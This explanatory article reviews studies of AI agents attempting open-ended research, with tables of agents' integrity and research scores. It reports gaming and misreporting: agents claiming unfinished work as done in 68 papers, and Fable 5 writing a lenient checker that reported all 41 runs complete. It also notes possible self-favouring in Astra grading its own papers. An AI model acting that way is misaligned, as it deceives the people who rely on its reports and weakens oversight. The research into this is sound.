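In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave Opus 4.8 the central questions of two unpublished papers that other researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was how far the personas of language models can be controlled, and the other was how to detect when data in a table no longer resemble the data a model was prepared for. The AI had six days, $3,000 to spend on its own reasoning, and separate funds for computing. Researchers who had written the original papers then graded the results as they would a conference submission.

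The graders rejected both, scoring the first 2 out of 6 and the second 1 out of 6. The AI had done all the engineering. It had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty computing set-ups and run hundreds of experiments. The graders thought its first hypotheses were reasonable and similar to their own early ideas, but it dropped them after small, weak experiments. In the work on personas, it had planned to spend at least 36 hours comparing three methods but settled on one after five hours.

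Criticism did not help much. Across the two projects, a separate AI reviewer never recommended acceptance and raised many of the faults that the human graders later found. The AI responded by adding caveats and narrowing its claims instead of starting again with a different approach. In the second project, it failed to find a working detector, argued that none could exist, and stopped with more than half of its $3,000 budget unspent.

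Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol and different supporting software. The result was similar, except that Sol found a realistic data set, whereas Opus had mostly worked without one. Sol spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, and only a few hundred dollars of it was left for writing the paper.

The graders may have been harsh, because they knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions in their own way. Some of the researchers who designed the study are also known for doubting that AI will soon begin runaway self-improvement. The researchers released the reviews so that others could check their interpretation. However, the papers also broke the conference's page limit and ignored other explicit instructions, and these faults depend little on the graders' taste.

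The original authors had worked on their questions for months, and the standard was that of a top conference. Most people could not have written either paper, so the rejections show only that the AI fell short of experts, not of a typical adult.

Together, the two studies suggest that having a score to aim for makes a large difference. But they don't isolate the score's effect, because Chen and colleagues' AI researchers also had shared results, many more attempts, and a narrower task. A better experiment would give the same model the same research question twice, once with a benchmark and once without.

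### Open problems in science

*Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reported a larger test in October, on 15 open problems in fields such as plasma physics and quantum computing. Ten scientists proposed follow-ups to their own papers and listed the conditions a good follow-up had to meet. The AI agents (models that can use tools and work through many steps on their own) saw these conditions in advance. The scientists had therefore fixed the direction and the standard, but in about half of the problems the agent still had to decide what experiment would answer the question.

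Nine agents each wrote 15 papers, and none of the 135 met every condition. The table shows how many individual items they passed. The integrity items cover whether the paper's claims match the work the agent did, and the research items cover what the scientist wanted from the follow-up.

| Agent | Integrity items passed | Research items passed | Papers passing every integrity item |
|---|---|---|---|
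| GPT-6 Astra | 97.8% | 83.6% | 11 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 80.0% | 4 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 88.7% | 74.9% | 6 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 71.0% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 66.8% | 0 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 60.2% | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 52.9% | 0 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 64.7% | 51.8% | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 44.3% | 0 |

The headline result of zero makes the agents look worse than they were. A paper failed if it missed a single item, and 128 papers had inadequate files or records, which is partly a paperwork problem. If passing 90% of the items had been enough, Astra would have met the scientists' conditions for success on four of its 15 papers. Lee and colleagues did not compare the agents with humans, so nobody knows how many scientists would have passed every item.

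Other failures were more serious. In 68 papers the agent claimed to have completed work it had not done, and 83 papers missed the scientific targets. Lee and colleagues read the records of 64 attempts and found that in 58 the agent had checked its own work too leniently. For example, Fable 5 planned a set of experiments, left four out of the schedule, and then wrote a program that checked the runs against the schedule instead of the plan. The program reported that all 41 runs were complete.

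Astra also graded the papers, including its own, which it may have scored too high. It graded each submission four times, but repeating the grading would not remove a consistent bias toward its own way of working.

### Letting AI choose the question

In all these studies, people had chosen the problem. In *Letting AI Formulate the Research Question*, Fujimura (2026) instead left the specific question to an agent built on GPT-6.1 Sol. The instructions suggested studying social problems with public data, and in each run the agent proposed at least twelve questions and picked one. Fujimura reported every run in the final evaluation, and all five produced a complete paper without human advice on the research. AI reviewers that read only the papers judged them at or near the standard of a conference workshop, which is lower than that of the main conference.

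No human expert judged whether the questions were worth asking, and there were no human-written questions to compare them with. The agent also had a procedure of about 2,400 words, developed by Fujimura over 13 earlier runs, for finding and scoring questions.

In one of those earlier runs, the instructions set the field as computer science, and 7 of the 15 candidate questions were about compression, storage or similar topics. The instructions had also limited the agent's storage and computing, and it seemed to have taken its topics from those limits. Fujimura then removed the field, added a sentence suggesting social problems, and told the agent not to draw topics from its limits. In the next run, 14 of the 15 candidates were about social problems.

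People's research interests also depend on what others suggest. But if a sentence or two can redirect almost all of an agent's questions, whoever writes the instructions is largely choosing those questions. Fujimura's comparisons were not controlled, because other parts of the instructions and sometimes the model changed between runs.

### Do checkable scores predict the rest?

Models that do better on ordinary benchmarks also seem to do better on ill-defined work, at least roughly. In Lee and colleagues' results, each newer Claude Opus model passed more research items than the one before, and Astra passed more than Sol. Newer models from these companies also tend to do better on ordinary benchmarks. Fable 5 beat Opus 4.8 on both the scientific follow-ups and freelance projects.

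The pattern has exceptions. Opus 5 passed more research items than Opus 4.8 but fewer integrity items, so it was better at the science and worse at reporting accurately what it had done. There are also too few models to measure the relationship well, and most of the evidence comes from work that already had a written standard. Hardly any scores exist for choosing a research question or advising someone how to live.

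Even a strong correlation between models would not show how well any of them does. Opus 4.8 produced better methods than experienced researchers when it had benchmarks to improve, but when it had none, its two papers scored only 2 and 1 out of 6, although the model's own benchmark scores were the same in both cases.

The gap between scores on Tier 4 and on the freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index has widened in percentage points. Tier 4 scores rose from about 5% to 97.6% in 14 months, while the best result on the Remote Labor Index rose from 2.5% to 15.8% in about eight. Percentages exaggerate differences in the middle of the scale, so the odds of success (successes divided by failures) are a fairer measure. The odds rose about sevenfold on the freelance projects and about 770-fold on Tier 4, or about 45-fold every eight months.

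By that measure, the checkable benchmark still improved much faster. But most of the difference comes from the jump between GPT-5.4 Pro and Astra, and the freelance figures predate Astra. AI may have made a similar jump on freelance work since then, or the jump may have been specific to mathematics.

There is much less evidence about how AI performance has changed in open-ended research, where even the standard of success is unclear. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat their test on more papers with Sol, Opus 5 and Fable 5. If the original authors still reject the results for the same reasons, AI systems will have improved on checkable tasks without gaining the judgement they lacked.
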